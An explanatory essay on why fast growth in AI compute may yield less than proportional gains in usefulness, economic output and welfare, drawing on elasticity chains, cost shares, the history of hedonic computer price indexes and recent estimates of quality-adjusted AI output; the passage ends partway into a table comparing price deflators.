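# Why growth in computing power may not bring proportional gains in AI's usefulness or in human welfare

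## Compute, capability, output and welfare: the terms and the links between them

Compute is the number of calculations that go into building and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers of the most advanced language models have increased their compute about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Economic output has grown far more slowly. In US private business outside farming, it grew 2.6% in 2025, slightly less than the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Korinek and McKelvey (2026) write in *Measuring the AI Economy* that economic commentators keep asking when AI will show up in national statistics. The economist Robert Solow similarly remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures.

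If the gains from compute were proportional, ten times the compute would bring people ten times the benefit, whether as useful work, income or a better life. No economic principle requires this, and AI could still be important and worth the money if the gains were less than proportional.

### Compute and capability

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. A chip that performs a thousand trillion of them a second takes about seventeen minutes to perform a million trillion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" more loosely, to mean the hardware, software and data centres that supply the calculations, but growth rates are calculated from the number of operations.

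Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers in response to examples. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A developer might train a translation model once, on millions of sentences, and then use a little inference compute on every letter a user pastes in. Data on how total compute divides between training and inference are so scarce that Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split.

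Effective compute also includes the contribution of better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new training recipe reaches an old model's test scores with a third of the calculations, effective compute is three times the physical count. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data raise efficiency about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide because outsiders often do not know how much compute a model took, and because models reach top scores on most tests too soon to leave a long trend. Gains in efficiency are also hard to separate from growth in compute, because some of the apparent improvement in software comes from training at larger scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language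 models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger.

Capability is what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. Measures of it include the share of exam questions a model answers correctly and the longest programming job it can finish alone. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step before answering came out.

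### Output and welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines it equivalently as everything that industry and government produce, less what they use up in producing it. A household's loaf of bread counts, but the baker's flour does not count a second time. Likewise, a household's AI subscription is consumption and enters GDP directly, while a law firm's is a cost of producing legal advice and enters only through the value of that advice. Korinek and McKelvey point out that most AI production is intermediate, like the law firm's subscription.

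Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, called the deflator, to remove the effect of price changes. If spending on chips doubles while the price of a given amount of chip performance halves, real output of chips quadruples. Measured real output would only double if the deflator did not include the fall in price.

Total factor productivity growth is the part of growth in real output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In 2025, labour input in US private business outside farming grew 1.1% and capital input 2.7%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines into input growth of 1.7%. Output grew 2.6%, and total factor productivity grew 0.8% (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). The Bureau's *Technical notes* describe this remainder as the joint result of new technology, economies of scale, resources moving between uses and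 other factors, so it is not a measure of AI's contribution. Computers count as capital, so a company that buys more servers raises measured input, and total factor productivity rises only if output grows by more than the extra input explains.

Consumer surplus is the value that users get from a good beyond what they pay for it. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and would have paid $50 has a surplus of $30. If the chatbot is free, the surplus is the full $50, and GDP records no purchase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites online choice experiments suggesting that the consumer surplus from chatbots substantially exceeds the revenue of the companies that sell them. Welfare, meaning how well off people are, is broader than consumer surplus and includes health, free time and security as well as anything people can buy.

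### The chain and its elasticities

At least four links connect compute to welfare. Compute produces capability, capability produces useful work once people put a model to a task, useful work adds to national output, and output adds to welfare. Some of the gain can be lost at every step. A model may do better on tests but no better on the job, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. An office may finish its reports a day early and produce nothing more with the time saved. National output may grow while most people receive little of the increase.

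Economists measure the leakage with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another, so an elasticity of one means proportional growth. Cunningham and colleagues, who study whether AI could speed up its own development, use the rule that the strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. For the chain from compute to welfare:

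overall elasticity = (capability to compute) × (work to capability) × (output to work) × (welfare to output)

Suppose the four values were 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Although none of these invented values is tiny, their product is only 0.1. Ten times the compute would therefore give 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times the benefit. Doubling the benefit would take 2^10, or about a thousand, times the compute.

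Even a low elasticity can bring large gains when compute grows quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year, an elasticity of 0.1 means that the benefit grows by a factor of 5^0.1, or about 17% a year. The US economy grows much more slowly. Even if compute had caused all of the 2.6% growth in US business output in 2025, the elasticity of that output to frontier training compute would have been only about 0.016. The long-run elasticity could be higher, since some benefits take years to arrive.

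The elasticity of a single link can mislead, because capability has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of Epoch AI's index and find that its elasticity with respect to training compute is about 6.5. In plain index points, the gain is about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a rate that has stayed roughly constant across many orders of magnitude. The same data therefore show increasing returns to compute on the first scale and diminishing returns on the second. The choice of scale does not affect the combined elasticity of work with respect to compute, because any change in the response of capability to compute is offset by the response of work to capability.

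Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, avoided the problem by measuring the first two links together. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them with help from one of 13 language models. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 6.3% less time per task, which implies an elasticity of about 0.03 between compute and work done per hour. There is less evidence on the later links. Cunningham and colleagues report "little direct evidence" on how GDP responds to capability.

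The chain also has branches. A person who uses a free chatbot to understand a diagnosis is better off without having bought anything, so that gain passes from useful work to welfare without going through national output. Where several paths lead to the same end, their elasticities add up. Other paths loop back: revenue from AI pays for more compute, and capable models help researchers find better algorithms. These loops are one reason to think that the total elasticity could approach or exceed one. Korinek and McKelvey give another reason. Earlier computers complemented human labour, which limited their effect to what people could do with them, whereas AI may come to replace labour, which would strengthen the later links.

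### The cost-share rule

National accountants rarely observe elasticities, so they infer them from spending. As a rule of thumb, an input's contribution to output growth is its share of total cost multiplied by its own growth rate. An input that makes up 1% of costs and grows 30% therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points to output growth.

The rule comes from considering a firm that minimises its costs. Such a firm adjusts its spending until an extra dollar would add the same output whichever input it bought. If compute takes 1% of the budget, then 1% more compute costs 0.01% of the budget and adds about 0.01% to output, so the elasticity equals the cost share. The proof also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly weights capital and labour by their shares of total cost. Its figures for 2025 imply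 a capital share of roughly three-eighths, since 0.375 × 2.7% capital growth plus 0.625 × 1.1% labour growth comes to the 1.7% growth in combined inputs. For very large increases, multiplying an input's growth by its cost share overstates the gain, and the calculation needs powers instead. Tripling an input with a 1% share multiplies output by 3^0.01, or about 1.011, which is a gain of 1.1% rather than the 2% given by simple multiplication.

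An input can therefore grow very fast and barely raise the total, so long as it remains a small part of costs. But this rule has limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that the cost share reflects what firms believe an input contributes, and firms may be wrong. Buyers also do not count benefits to people who did not pay for the compute, such as rivals who copy an idea or customers who would have paid more. And if people find enough new uses for cheap compute, its share of total cost rises, and each further percent of growth in compute adds more to the total.

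### Diminishing, small, or not worthwhile

People who doubt the returns to AI spending may mean that the returns diminish, that they are small, or that the spending is not worthwhile. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

Compute has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less than the one before. A June 2026 post on the economics blog Conversable Economist applies this idea to users, who may value extra speed and power highly up to some point and much less beyond it. If so, a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted AI output would increase its value to them by less than 2,000%.

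Small returns are different from diminishing returns. A program that saves one second every time it runs has returns that don't diminish, but the total saving may always be small. With an elasticity of 0.1, returns diminish steeply, but the benefit would still rise 17% a year at recent rates of compute growth.

Whether a larger training run is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how many people benefit. Suppose a run ten times larger costs an extra $1 billion and saves workers 6.3% of their time, as Merali estimates. If the model serves workers whose pay adds up to $1 trillion a year, the time saved is worth about $63 billion a year, provided they put it to use. If their pay adds up to $1 billion, the same elasticity yields savings worth only $63 million a year, and the developer may never recover its money. Merali projects from these modest effects a gain of about 20% in US productivity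 over a decade, assuming the models stay cheap to run.

The cost-share reasoning leads to a general test. More compute is worth buying as long as the elasticity of benefit with respect to compute exceeds spending on compute as a fraction of the total benefit. At an elasticity of 0.1, a buyer can spend up to a tenth of the benefit on compute before another dollar returns less than a dollar of benefit.

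### Why compute grows faster than the money spent on it

The compute a buyer gets equals the money spent times the calculations per dollar, so when chips improve, compute grows faster than spending. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that, from 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation.

The price per chip has risen over the longer run. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. The improvement comes in spurts. Performance per dollar hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures all use peak speeds from specification sheets, and the gain on real workloads can be quite different.

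Compute has also grown faster than spending in AI training. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49, the annual growth in compute per dollar, gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. US totals show the same gap. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI compute has recently grown about 144% a year, and physical compute about 213%.

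Some of the mismatch between compute and its benefits therefore comes from counting calculations when the cost is in dollars. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the gap, though. A benefit that grows 17% a year has an elasticity of 0.1 to compute that grows fivefold a year, and of about 0.13 to spending that grows 3.5-fold.

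## How economists adjust computer prices for quality

A $2,200 desktop computer in 1993 might have had a 33-megahertz processor, 8 megabytes of memory and a 210-megabyte hard drive. By 1998, as Holdway points out in *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, the same money could buy a 450-megahertz processor, 128 megabytes of memory and an 8,000-megabyte hard drive. Over those five years, an index of sticker prices would show no change, an index of the price per megahertz would show a fall of 93%, and an index of the price per megabyte of disk would show a fall of 97%. None of these indexes measures the change in the price of a computer of constant quality, which statisticians need to deflate spending on computers. To estimate that change, they have to decide how much each improvement is worth.

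### Matched models

The simplest method, the matched-model index, compares prices only for identical machines. Suppose model A costs $1,000 in January and $900 in February, while model B goes from $2,000 to $1,700. The price ratios are 0.90 and 0.85, so an index that weights the two models equally falls by 12.5%. If model C, which is faster than B, goes on sale in February for $2,000, it enters the index only in March, when it has an earlier price for comparison. Until then, statisticians in effect assume that its quality-adjusted price moved in line with the prices of A and B.

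That assumption is harmless when most models stay on sale unchanged, but computer models rarely do. In one set of personal computer data that Holdway cites, only 8% of the 1989 models were still sold unchanged in 1990, and only 3% of the 1991 models in 1992. Desktops in the Producer Price Index, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the prices producers receive, lasted about three months.

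*Introduction to "Price Measurements and Their Uses"* (Foss, Manser and Young 1993) describes the rules of thumb the Bureau traditionally used when a maker changed a model but could not put a cost on the change. If the change was small, the Bureau ignored it. If the change was large and the new model cost more, the Bureau attributed the whole price difference to quality. If the new model cost less, the Bureau assumed that quality had not changed and counted the difference as a price cut, so it missed the improvement in any computer that was both better and cheaper.

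Matched-model indexes can also be misleading when makers stop cutting the prices of old products. If a chip sells for $300 until its maker withdraws it, and a much faster one then arrives at $300, no matched price falls. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that the official index for microprocessors had this problem after the early 2000s. Their preferred alternative fell 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, according to the Bureau's *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors*. The matched-model method can still work well with frequent enough data. Wasshausen and Moulton's *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP* cites research on 1990s computers and chips in which detailed matched-model indexes came within about two percentage points of indexes that explicitly adjust for quality.

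### The hedonic regression

The explicit adjustment uses a hedonic regression, a statistical estimate of how a product's price depends on its characteristics. Andrew Court coined the name in the late 1930s while studying car prices, because he wanted to account for the happiness that people got from better cars. For computers, a simple version is:

price = b₀ + b₁ × speed + b₂ × memory + b₃ × disk size + … + error

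An analyst collects the prices and specifications of many models on sale at the same time, and a computer program finds the coefficients (the b's) that fit those prices most closely. Each coefficient estimates how much more a machine sells for when it has one more unit of a characteristic and is otherwise the same. When a model in the price index changes, the analyst subtracts the estimated value of the improvement before comparing prices:

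quality-adjusted change = (new price − value of improvement) ÷ old price − 1

In June 1999 the Bureau of Labor Statistics ran such a regression on 685 desktop computers, using prices from manufacturers' websites. Some of its estimates, as Holdway reports them, were:

| Characteristic | Estimated effect on price |
|---|---|
| One more megahertz of processor speed | $3.533 |
| One more megabyte of memory | $1.686 |
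| One more megabyte of hard disk | $0.020 |
| A DVD drive | $95.46 |
| A Celeron processor instead of a Pentium II | −$277.54 |
| The brand of "Company A" | $257.23 |

Holdway gives the example of a $1,500 computer whose maker doubles its memory from 32 to 64 megabytes without changing the price. The Bureau values the extra memory at 32 × $1.686, or $53.95, and subtracts this from the price. The adjusted price is $1,446.05, 3.6% less than before. If the maker had also raised the processor speed from 400 to 450 megahertz, the Bureau would have subtracted another 50 × $3.533, or $176.65, and the index for this machine would have fallen 15.4%.

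Hedonic adjustment therefore already weights hardware by its market value rather than simply counting it. Doubling this computer's memory raised its market value by only a few percent, because memory accounted for a small part of what people paid for.

Academic researchers often let the regression produce the index directly. They pool data from two or more periods and add a variable for the date:

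ln(price) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(speed) + … + d × (1 in the later year, 0 in the earlier) + error

If d is −0.20, the price of a machine with given specifications falls to e^−0.20, or 0.82, times its earlier level, a drop of 18%. The Bureau preferred to keep its usual index of prices reported by producers and use regressions only to value changes in specifications.

Both versions depend on choosing the right characteristics. The 1999 equation explained about 96% of the variation in prices, but a close fit at one date does not guarantee that a megahertz will represent the same performance a year later. Two processors with the same clock speed can perform very differently. Triplett complains in *Performance Measures for Computers* that studies of mainframes, the large central computers of earlier decades, had come to measure speed over a realistic mix of instructions, but studies of personal computers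 mostly returned to clock speed. Brand is also hard to account for. A machine from Company A sold for $257 more than its listed features could explain, perhaps because buyers trusted the company's name or warranty.

### The index from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and IBM

Until 1985 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, assumed that computer prices never changed, so in its figures real investment in computers grew exactly as fast as spending on them. The Bureau then worked with IBM on a price index for mainframes, disk drives, printers and other equipment, using list prices from 1972 to 1984. For mainframe processors, they used a regression that related price to memory capacity and to the speed of executing instructions.

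As Triplett (1991) explains in *Hedonic Methods in Statistical Agency Environments*, the index still compared prices for the same machine in two years. Statisticians used the regression only when a machine was on sale in just one of those years, to estimate what it would have cost in the other.

The index entered the national accounts in December 1985. It showed that computer prices had fallen 83% between 1972 and 1984, or about 14% a year, so a dollar bought nearly six times as much measured computing in 1984 as in 1972. Foss and colleagues report that adopting the index raised measured growth in real gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, from 3.8% to 4.1% a year for 1982–88.

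Part of that increase came from an unrelated feature of the accounts. Statisticians at the time valued every year's output at 1982 prices, so they counted a computer sold in 1988 at the much higher price it would have cost in 1982. The economist Edward Denison calculated that by 1988 computers had three and a third times as much weight in real output as in actual spending. In 1992 the Bureau introduced alternative measures with weights that change over time.

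The choice of method also mattered for personal computers. The Bureau's matched-model index for them, added two years later, fell 16% a year between 1982 and 1988. A preliminary hedonic study that Foss and colleagues discuss found a fall of about 25% a year over the same period.

Wasshausen and Moulton report that prices for business investment in computers and related equipment fell by an average of 16.9% a year from 1959 to 2005. When prices fall, the measured quantity of computers bought can grow much faster than spending on them. According to official figures in Triplett's survey of performance measures, US investment in computers rose 44% in dollars between 1995 and 2000, while the measured quantity rose fivefold. Over the next two years, spending fell 20%, but the measured quantity rose another 15%.

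Even so, quality adjustment added little to GDP growth once the 1982 weights were no longer used. Between 2001 and 2005 the average price of a personal computer fell 4.9% a year, while the quality-adjusted index fell 16.4%. As with the cost-share rule, the small share of computers in GDP, about 0.8%, limits the effect. Wasshausen and Moulton multiply that share by the 11.5-point difference between the two rates and conclude that the adjustment added less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

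### Cost of production or value to the user

Suppose a manufacturer learns to double a computer's speed without spending more on each machine. Some economists would say that quality has not changed, because the faster machine takes no more resources to build. Others would say that it has improved by whatever the extra speed is worth to the user. Triplett (1982), in *Concepts of Quality in Input and Output Price Measures*, associates the production-cost view with Denison and says most economists favour the user-value view, though nobody had formally justified it.

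The two views can give quite different numbers. Birth-control pills cost little to make compared with what they were worth to many users. Smog-control devices, which the law required, added to the cost of a car but did little for its buyer.

Triplett argues that the right way to value improvements in computers depends on the purpose. Statisticians measuring the computer industry's output should value them by production cost, while those measuring how much computing an insurance company has should value them by what they do for the company. In a competitive market in equilibrium, the two valuations should be similar, because makers add speed until the last unit of speed costs as much to produce as buyers will pay for it. Hedonic regressions use market prices, which reflect both.

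Denison was not persuaded, and in March 1990 he debated the matter with Zvi Griliches, the economist who had revived hedonic methods in 1961, at a workshop in Washington. The discussion was published as Denison, Hulten and colleagues' *Panel Discussion*. Denison called the new computer index "neither fish nor fowl" because it measured neither what computers cost to make nor what they contributed to production.

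One of Denison's objections was that the index ignores the other things computing requires, such as labour. If two new computers each do twice as much as an old one, but the first needs half as much labour to run and the second needs twice as much, output per hour of labour is four times as high with the first as with the second. The index still counts them as the same amount of computer. Denison also suspected that as computers gained features, the average owner used a smaller share of them.

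Griliches replied that people could make the same complaint about any product. Some car buyers do not care about upholstery, but others do, so upholstery has a market price. In his view, a hedonic regression simply estimates what a machine would have cost last year had it been on sale. Griliches (1991), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, calls the idea of using only cost "preposterous", although he accepts that cost and user value are both useful concepts. He claims only that hedonics can estimate missing prices and the "marginal market valuation" of characteristics, and does not expect it to reveal how much satisfaction buyers get.

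According to Foss and colleagues, none of the other panellists agreed with Denison that the index was inappropriate. As a deflator, it was plainly better than assuming that prices never changed. Denison's doubts are a stronger objection to treating growth in the quantity of computing as growth in its benefits, a step that neither man needed to take.

### What the marginal buyer pays

In the 1999 regression, 50 extra megahertz added about $177 to the price of a desktop. A film editor might have been willing to pay $1,000 for the extra speed and a typist only $20, so the editor would buy the faster machine and the typist the slower one. As Triplett notes in his survey of performance measures, the $177 measures the value of the extra speed only for a buyer who would be equally happy with either machine at those prices.

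The economist Sherwin Rosen generalized this in 1974. When buyers have different needs, each chooses a machine at the point where the hedonic curve touches the curve of what that buyer is willing to pay. The slope there therefore equals what the buyer would pay for a little more speed. It doesn't measure what the buyer would have paid for all the speed below that point. The shape of the whole curve also depends on how buyers are spread along it.

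Denison made a related point about how a single firm uses computing. He described demand as "a schedule, not a point". Relative to other business prices, computers in 1988 cost 4% of what they had in 1973, so firms must have been using them for jobs that would not have been worth the money before. The index still gives each unit of computing the same value.

Suppose an office has ten jobs that each need an hour of computer time. The most valuable job is worth $100, the next $90, and so on down to $10. At $95 an hour, the office buys one hour. When the price falls to $15, it buys nine.

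The quantity of computing has grown ninefold, but the total value of the jobs has grown only 5.4-fold, from $100 to $540. Valuing the nine hours at the old price would overstate this total at $855, and valuing them at the new price would understate it at $135. The same fall in price has increased the office's surplus after paying for the time 81-fold, from $5 to $405. The price index alone is not enough to calculate either growth figure, because both depend on what the jobs are worth.

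### When the index and user value part

Buyers may also pay for speed they cannot yet use. Feenstra and Knittel (2009), in *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, define the true price of computing as a machine's price divided by the services it provides, which depend on both the hardware and the software of the day. A hedonic adjustment like that of the Bureau of Labor Statistics would put a valid limit on the change in this true price if computers lasted only one period. But computers last for years, and a sensible buyer who expects more demanding software will "overbuy" hardware now.

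Suppose this year's $1,500 computer has $300 worth of improvements over last year's, but current software uses only $100 worth. The hedonic index falls 20%, while the price of the services the buyer gets today falls less than 7%. The purchase is still reasonable, because next year's software may use the rest of the improvements.

Feenstra and Knittel tested this idea by combining monthly hedonic regressions for 1997–2001 with records of every personal computer that the University of California, Davis, bought over a similar period. They used the hardware choices to estimate how hardware and software together produced useful services. Before 2000, an index built by the Bureau's method generally fell faster than the true price at current levels of software. By the end of 2001, the two matched closely when the comparison began in some months. In these data from a single university, the index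 therefore overstated the price decline only temporarily.

In Feenstra and Knittel's model, new software makes hardware more useful, but the price index counts the gain too early. An old joke in the computer industry, "what Andy giveth, Bill taketh away", describes a worse case, in which Andy Grove's Intel made faster chips and Bill Gates's Microsoft wrote software that used up the speed. The gain never comes if new software merely does the old work more slowly.

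In the 1980s, growth in what the best mainframes could do was a poor guide to the typical buyer's gain. *How Much Better is Bigger, Faster & Cheaper?* (Brown and Greenstein, 1995) used a model of demand to estimate what improvements in commercial mainframes were worth to buyers during that decade. Its index of the cost of reaching a given level of satisfaction fell rapidly, so the gains were substantial. But most buyers started the decade with a small mainframe and still bought a small one at the end, despite much lower prices and far larger machines on the market. A few buyers took full advantage of the new capacity, but the majority outweighed them in the average.

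For an earlier period, Greenstein's *From Superminis to Supercomputers* puts more emphasis on new capabilities. He argues that innovation in the late 1960s and 1970s removed technical limits on what computers could do, and that many of the new services appeared on larger systems. These findings are compatible if a new capability is worth a lot to a minority of users and little to everyone else.

Hedonic indexes can also miss most of the benefit to buyers. In *Product Innovations, Price Indices and the (Mis)Measurement of Economic Performance*, Trajtenberg (1990) studied CT scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into cross-sectional images of the body. He built a price index from estimates of buyers' gains. By this measure, the real price fell by an average of 55% a year over the technology's first decade. A hedonic index captured only a small fraction of this decline, and an index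 with no quality adjustment rose substantially.

Griliches had explained on the 1990 panel how such a gap can arise. Suppose that no computer on sale has more than 64 megabytes of memory, and that memory costs $1.686 a megabyte, as in the 1999 regression. A 128-megabyte version then goes on sale for $108 more. The regression predicts that price, so the hedonic index does not change. But someone who would have paid $1,000 for the extra memory, and could not buy it before, is now almost $900 better off. The index also misses losses when a model that some people still want is taken off the market. Griliches judged that, on balance, official figures understated the gains from new technology.

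Triplett's survey gives a larger example from aerodynamics. Engineers used to rely on wind tunnels and test flights to learn how air moves over a wing, but simulation largely replaced these tests once computers became powerful enough to solve the equations. A benchmark that times existing jobs on a new computer doesn't measure the value of jobs that were previously impossible.

The errors probably depend on the age of the technology. Trajtenberg expects conventional measures to miss the most in a product's early years, when each new model makes something new possible. The overstatement Feenstra and Knittel describe arises in a mature market, where machines already do the usual work and people buy spare capacity. A price index for AI models could contain both errors, since programmers and casual users of the same model may be at quite different stages.

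### Pricing the service

Another approach is to price what a device does. In the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus did this for lighting by estimating the cost of a lumen-hour, a unit that combines the amount of light with how long it lasts. People have lit their homes with fires, oil lamps, gas and electric bulbs, and a regression on product features could not sensibly compare an oil lamp with a light bulb.

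The calculation requires only the price of fuel and the amount of light each unit of fuel produces. A traditional 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens, and a modern LED bulb gives the same light with about 10 watts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand hours of light costs $9 with the old bulb and $1.50 with the new one. The price of light has fallen 83%, although an index of electricity prices would show no change. Nordhaus found that the price of light had fallen enormously over two centuries, whereas a conventional index of lighting prices would have risen.

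Griliches wanted a similar history of computation, from the abacus through desk calculators to the personal computer, and wrote in 1991 that nobody had produced one. Nordhaus later supplied much of it. According to Triplett's survey, Nordhaus extended the record of computing prices back another half-century before the first commercial computers, and found that prices fell faster after those computers arrived than before.

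This method avoids having to value each feature of a machine, but economists still have to choose which service to price. Calculations are easy to count, but few people want them for their own sake. A finished tax return or a correct diagnosis is closer to what people want, but much harder to define consistently over time. The price of a service also doesn't show what the last unit is worth, since a lumen-hour costs the same over an operating table as in an empty corridor, where it is worth much less.

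## How fast AI output grows when it is adjusted for quality

Software companies usually buy AI by the token, a fragment of text about three-quarters of a word long, and pay for both the tokens they send and the tokens they get back. A token from a 2026 model usually does more for the customer than one from a 2023 model, so counting tokens ignores improvements in quality, just as counting computers does. After correcting for this, Korinek and McKelvey find that US output of AI grew more than 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025, though most of that growth disappears with a different price index.

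### From electricity to spending

Companies rarely publish how much AI computation they do, so Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of how much electricity data centres use. They divide the power among types of chip, based on each type's share of the stock and the power it draws, and calculate how many hours each type ran. Multiplying those hours by the chip's speed gives compute, and multiplying them by its rental price gives spending. For example, a data centre with enough power to run 1,000 chips all year provides 8.76 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, these are worth about $17.5 million, even if the owner uses the chips itself.

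| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spending on AI compute | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| US AI compute, as a number of Nvidia H100 chips | 1.09 million | 3.41 million | 10.7 million |

These figures imply that the yearly cost of one H100's worth of compute fell from about $34,000 to $20,500. The whole drop comes from the switch to newer chips, because the method holds the rent for each type of chip constant. If rents for older chips fell, spending grew more slowly than the table shows. A separate worldwide estimate, based on chip sales, suggests faster growth in spending, at 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with 145% and 142% for the United States.

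### The price of a fixed level of performance

Korinek and McKelvey use a price index to convert spending on inference into a quantity of output. The underlying prices come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, for which Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models. They sorted the models into tiers by benchmark score and recorded the lowest price in each tier. Korinek and McKelvey combine the monthly changes in these lowest prices into one index. It falls about 97% a year, so tokens of a given quality become 35 times cheaper each year.

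Answers also get longer. On benchmark questions, models use about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, which cancels part of the saving. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens at $35 per million, so it costs 3.5 cents. A year later it takes 2,200 tokens at $1 per million and costs 0.22 cents. The price of an answer has fallen about 16-fold, or 94%:

35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16

Spending on inference grew about 2.44-fold a year, so the quantity of inference output grew about 39-fold:

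2.44 × 16 ≈ 39

Cheaper chips need no separate adjustment here, because token prices already reflect them.

Training has no comparable market price, so Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance falls by about 65% a year. Each calculation therefore achieves as much as nearly three did the year before. Since physical compute grew 3.1-fold, training output grew almost ninefold.

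The average of 39 and nearly 9 is about 24, their estimate of how many times larger AI production became each year. That is growth of 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025. They use a simple average because they assume that half of all compute goes to training. If three-quarters did, the same calculation would give about 16-fold growth.

The inference index works much like Nordhaus's price of light, with a tier of benchmark performance in place of the lumen-hour. Because it compares prices only within a tier, it does not depend on how much better one tier is than another. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so the index leaves out the benefit of a capability that nobody could buy before. Griliches described the same omission in computer prices.

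But in building the index, Korinek and McKelvey also assume that the cheapest model in a tier is as good as the others, and they apply its price to spending on all models. They acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and that people may use overpowered models for simple jobs or use AI where it helps only slightly. Because they combine the cost of compute with the price of tokens, they also have to assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed roughly constant.

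### An AI economy worth $31 trillion

Korinek and McKelvey then imagine all AI activity taking place on an island that imports electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy. What the island produces, minus what it imports, is "AI GDP". The estimate for 2025 is:

| Component | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training compute, counted as investment in models | $109.6 billion |
| AI services | + $164.4 billion |
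| Electricity | − $11.9 billion |
| Labour in data centres | − $0.4 billion |
| Labour for AI services | − $11.0 billion |
| **AI GDP** | **$250.7 billion** |

This is about as much as US passenger airlines take in. Some of the components are assumptions. The figure for AI services is spending on inference compute multiplied by 1.5 to allow for the companies' margins, and labour for those services is set at 10% of that spending.

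To remove price changes, Korinek and McKelvey use a chained Fisher index, the method behind official US GDP. For each pair of consecutive years, they calculate growth at the earlier year's prices and again at the later year's, take the geometric mean (the square root of the product), and then multiply the yearly results together. By this method, real AI GDP grows about 27-fold a year and 744-fold over two years. It grows faster than AI production because the island's imports grow more slowly than its output. Multiplying AI GDP in 2023, $41.9 billion, by 744 gives $31.2 trillion for 2025 in 2023 dollars, about the size of the whole US economy.

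The $31 trillion figure is AI GDP for 2025 in 2023 dollars, an amount nobody paid or would have paid. In 2025 dollars, the same index puts AI GDP at $251 billion in 2025 and only $337 million in 2023, although the actual figure for 2023 was $41.9 billion. The growth is 744-fold with either base year. When prices change this much, one industry's real dollars can't be meaningfully compared with another's, so the $31 trillion can't be treated as a share of US GDP.

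The index gives a rough idea of how many more answers of 2023 quality the sector could supply in 2025, but not of how many more answers people needed. An accountant who had one question a day for a chatbot in 2023 did not have 744 a day two years later. Korinek and McKelvey say their index measures growth in what AI could produce, and they leave open whether people's welfare will rise in proportion. They compare the sector to a country whose exports multiply while its export prices collapse.

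Most of this growth would not appear in US GDP even if official statisticians adopted the new deflator. Suppose a law firm uses $1 million of AI services to produce $10 million of legal advice, and statisticians discover that the services are 16 times better than they had thought. They would raise the AI company's real output and the law firm's real inputs by the same amount, and the two corrections would cancel out. GDP would change only if the advice itself had become better or cheaper in a way that statisticians had missed.

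Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that all the measured improvement passes through to final goods and services. Real US GDP growth would then have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The 2025 correction is larger than that year's entire growth in US business output, which was 2.6%.

The upper bound also depends on which year's prices are used. In 2023, AI GDP was about 0.15% of a US economy of nearly $28 trillion. At 2023 prices, 27-fold growth in a sector of that size adds about 3.9 points to GDP growth in 2024. At 2024 prices, it adds only about a third of a point, because the entire sector was then worth $102 billion in an economy of about $29 trillion. Applying the Fisher method to these two numbers gives about 2 points.

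Korinek and McKelvey are concerned that errors in measuring AI could become large if AI begins to replace human labour rather than assist it. They do not claim that these errors materially affect GDP today.

### A much slower index

*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), estimates a far slower fall in prices. It uses the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 at $45 per million tokens. Each price is the average of the model's input and output token prices. These prices trend downward by 24.5% a year. When each price is divided by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to adjust for quality, the fall is 38.5% a year.

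Applying each deflator to the same growth in spending, 2.44-fold a year, shows how much the choice matters:

| Deflator | Fall in price per year | Growth in inference output per year |
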